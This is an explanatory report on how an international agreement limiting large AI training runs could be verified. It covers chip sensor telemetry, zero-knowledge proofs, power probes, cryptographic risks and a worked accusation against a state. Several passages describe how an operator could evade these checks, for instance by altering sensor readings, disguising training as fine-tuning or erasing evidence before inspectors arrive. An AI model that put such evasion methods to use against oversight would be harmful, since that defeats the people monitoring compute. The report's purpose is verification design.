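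Chips also have sensors, and reading them adds no overhead. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine of these readings, taken once a second, on nine types of Nvidia chip. It detected 98.9% of training runs and raised a false alarm on 3.1% of other work, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 32. A positive result would therefore raise a 50% belief in illicit training to 97%, but a 1% belief to only about 25%. Repeating the test would help less than the ratio suggests, because an innocent program that resembles training will probably cause the same false alarm every time. The readings also pass through software that the operator controls, so the method works only if the hardware prevents the operator from altering them.

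### Proofs that keep the data secret

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The operator fingerprints its model, runs it, and writes the calculation as a very large set of equations. The verifier then sends random challenges that an operator with a false result will almost certainly fail. A technique called sumcheck makes this manageable by checking a sum of 2^n terms in n short rounds, so about a billion terms take 30 rounds.

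Checking a proof takes seconds or less, but producing one is slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that the zkLLM system needed 803 seconds to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed one text of 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words). Proving one step of fine-tuning, a lighter kind of training, takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Proving times are falling quickly. The survey also lists a system from the company Attestable that proves 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model on a single H100 chip.

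Faster methods tend to prove less or reveal more. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes one that fingerprints a whole run of a 7-billion-parameter model in 5.8 milliseconds, but each proof shows the verifier some of the model's weights. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes another, which proves how well a finished model performs on texts that an auditor chooses after the developer has fingerprinted the model. Proving the main operations of a 13-billion-parameter model takes 131 seconds, however long the training lasted. But the proof does not show how the model was trained, which is what an accusation of illicit training is about.

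Random sampling makes even slow proofs practical. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips producing proofs at zkLLM's speed could monitor a fleet of 200,000. After a day without a failure, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the answers broke the rules. All these proofs cover only work that the operator has declared, so they can't show that a chip did nothing else.

| Check | Stage in December 2026 | What it would miss |
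|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints of all traffic in and out | Design | Work that stays inside the building |
| Exact recomputation of answers | Prototype, June 2026 | Work missing from the records |
| Recomputation of training steps | Proposal, with a few experiments | Some kinds of forged record |
| Attestation by chips | On sale, with known flaws | Anything done by a chip whose security somebody has broken |
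| Readings from a chip's own sensors | Prototype, June 2026 | Training by an operator who can alter the readings |
| Clamp-on power probe | Prototype on one chip, September 2026 | Some disguised training; the model's purpose |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Prototypes, improving since 2024 | Work that nobody declared |

### The cryptographic weaknesses of late 2026

Fingerprints, signatures and zero-knowledge proofs all depend on cryptography, and AI companies announced new weaknesses in it in late 2026. In November, Google DeepMind said its AI agents, working with human experts, had found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA, an old system for encrypting and signing data. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced weaknesses that their own models had found. They had restricted access to the details and said the public faced no immediate threat.

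The RSA results do little to weaken the checks described here. Hash functions do not use RSA, and the proof systems that Xia and colleagues survey rely on hashes, elliptic curves or lattices. A chip that signed its statements with a 1024-bit RSA key might be vulnerable, but designers can choose a different kind of signature. Nobody outside the companies and the government can tell whether the undisclosed weaknesses matter more for these checks without knowing which systems they affect.

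A flaw in the signature scheme would let somebody forge a chip's signed statements. A flaw in elliptic curves could allow false proofs, though it would not affect hash-based proofs. A flaw in the hash function would be worse, because an operator might then prepare an innocent file and an incriminating one with the same fingerprint, and produce whichever suited it. Using two unrelated hash functions at once would reduce this risk and take little extra computing. Power measurements do not depend on any of these methods, which is a good reason to collect them too.

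### Three designs compared

The RAND paper, the MIRI draft and *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative) all combine records fingerprinted in advance with later tests. They differ mainly in what the two sides have to trust.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six layers of verification, so that the system can still work if one fails. Three are technical: security features in chips, network taps and sensors. The others are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The layers that depend on people could start soonest because they need no new hardware. The paper counts hundreds of named contributors to each of several leading models, any of whom might talk, although a state could use a smaller and more loyal team.

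Harack and colleagues propose that the two sides jointly build and guard a neutral data centre. The accused state would send its encrypted records there, and programs agreed by both sides would test them without showing them to anyone. Digital fingerprints of the records could come from confidential computing or from new network hardware. Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on computing in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort.

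Cankaya does not want rivals to share a trusted chip, because a manufacturer can hide a flaw that even an electron microscope would probably miss. The tests would run in the accused state's building, on three small groups of computers: one that the accused trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one from a third party. The groups would release a result only if all three agreed. The draft's goal is equipment that states could install within weeks or months, for less than a tenth of what the monitored hardware costs.

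A neutral data centre would probably convince other countries more easily, because they could inspect it themselves. Cankaya's arrangement might be easier for the accused state to accept, since its secrets would never leave the building, but every monitored site would need its own heavily guarded audit room. The RAND design has an advantage over the MIRI draft for an accusation that begins with a tip, because the draft doesn't specify what an investigation would involve. The draft warns against escalating over ambiguous technical signs, and gives the intelligence on Iraqi weapons as an example.

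### A worked accusation

Suppose an agreement forbids training runs of more than 10^26 operations, the limit used in the earlier example. One state has declared a cluster of 100,000 chips and says it only serves users. An insider tells a rival government that about a third of the chips spent 90 days training a new model. At the speed assumed earlier, that would just reach the limit. The rival passes the tip to the verifier, which asks what the cluster was doing during those 90 days. The accused state repeats that it was serving users.

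The cluster had 216 million chip-hours available in 90 days. The verifier tests a few thousand records at random and finds them all accurate. It then estimates that an efficient operator could have done all the recorded work in 140 million chip-hours. The other 76 million, about 35% of the total, are unaccounted for, which fits the tip fairly well.

This is still not proof, because the share of a chip's capacity that an operator uses can vary from below 1% to around 90%. The state could say that its engineers are 35% less efficient than the verifier assumed. The power records can help test that claim, since chips waiting for requests leave a different trace from chips that are training. The verifier could also ask the state to run its claimed workload under the same meters and see whether the traces match.

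The state would have a strong defence if the traces looked like ordinary service and the verifier could account for nearly all of the chip-hours. But with a 10% margin of error, the verifier could not rule out that 10,000 chips had been training throughout, a total of about 3 × 10^25 operations. It could therefore report that the state had not broken the limit at this site, but it could not say that no training had taken place there.

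The case against the state would be very strong if meters on some 33,000 chips recorded the dips caused by weight updates for weeks while the declared records contained no training. The case would be stronger still if a file the size of a large model had left the building with no innocent explanation. The state would fail the fingerprint test if it could not produce a record matching one of its fingerprints, whatever the missing record contained. The verifier could publish the dates, the number of chips and the relevant fingerprints. The accused state would hold the same measurements, so it could dispute particular figures instead of only calling the accusation a fabrication.

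If a recomputed answer does not match the original, the cause may be in doubt. The state may have lied about the software, the equipment may have failed, or the chip may have been doing something else. Random memory errors can explain only a few such cases. The RAND paper cites studies that found up to about 30 errors per billion hours of a device's operation. At that rate, the whole cluster would have six or seven errors in 90 days, or a few dozen if each chip counts as several devices. Thirty mismatches in a sample of 3,000 would need another explanation, though it could be a software bug.

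The state might also admit to some training but say that customers were fine-tuning models on rented chips. This explanation looks much like the disguise that Gargiulo and Kulp found hardest to detect. The verifier would have to ask for the customers' records, and the agreement would have to say whether fine-tuning counts as serving users.

### An undeclared site, or a refusal

If the insider describes a site the state has never declared, almost none of these checks can begin, because there are no meters, taps or earlier fingerprints. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes more generally that methods for monitoring chips cannot rule out work in secret data centres. The verifier would have to rely, until it could send inspectors, on signs detectable from outside the site, records of chip sales and more insiders.

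The legal question might be simpler, though. If the agreement requires states to declare every large cluster, inspectors can establish a breach by finding an undeclared one, whatever it was computing, just as Syria's failure to declare its reactor was a breach.

Proving that the site had trained a model would be much harder. Cankaya estimates that overwriting a group of servers' working memory would take tens of minutes, and their disks a few hours. A state with a day's warning could erase most of the evidence of what its chips had computed, but it would struggle to move 32,000 chips out of a building unnoticed in that time. If the inspectors find an empty warehouse with no sign of a recent move, everyone should trust the tip less, as they should have after the clean bunkers at Taji.

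A state might instead refuse to let the inspectors in. The RAND paper notes that an agreement could treat refusal as a breach in itself, and that verifiers could also presume it indicates a real violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation. The verifier should keep these two findings separate, because the refusal is public and can be confirmed without secret intelligence, while the violation behind it is only inferred.

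A state's refusal to be inspected is stronger evidence of guilt when it would lose little by agreeing, so protecting its secrets during an inspection makes a refusal more informative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of guilty states would refuse an inspection, and that 20% of innocent ones would too because they fear for their military or commercial secrets. Refusal would then be 4 times as likely from a guilty state as from an innocent one, and would raise the estimated probability of guilt from 50% to 80%. If a method that protected secrets better reduced innocent refusals to 4%, refusal would be 20 times as likely from a guilty state and would raise the probability from 50% to 95%.

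### Stolen secrets, delays and missing records

An accused state has good reason to fear that inspectors will steal its models. Fingerprints reveal nothing useful, and the audit computers would release little more than a verdict. But Gargiulo and Kulp acknowledge that researchers have used similar physical measurements to recover the designs and weights of neural networks, so inspectors could use a power probe to steal a model. A slower probe would probably reduce the risk. Their probe took ten million readings a second, but the program worked almost as well with 1/256 as many. Someone could also rig an audit computer to leak one bit of information each time it failed, so Cankaya proposes an agreed limit on failures.

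Delay is harder to deal with. Sensors can identify training from a five-second sample, but exchanging letters and negotiating access could take weeks, by which time the run might have finished. The verifier could ask for a pause, but stopping 100,000 chips for two weeks would disrupt users and cost about $67 million at $2 per chip-hour, the RAND paper's rental price for an H100. An agreement could make the accuser pay if the investigation found nothing. That would discourage careless accusations, but it might also deter a government with a good but incomplete tip.

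An operator can delete its records but cannot hide the deletion, because the verifier already holds their fingerprints. Storing the records costs around 0.01% as much as running the model. Privacy is the bigger difficulty, since the records include what users typed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests keeping them for a short time, perhaps only days, especially when no discrepancy has appeared. That would make many tips useless, since an insider may take months to come forward. A possible compromise, also in the paper, is for the verifier to choose a random sample of fingerprints without seeing the data, and for the operator to keep only the matching records.
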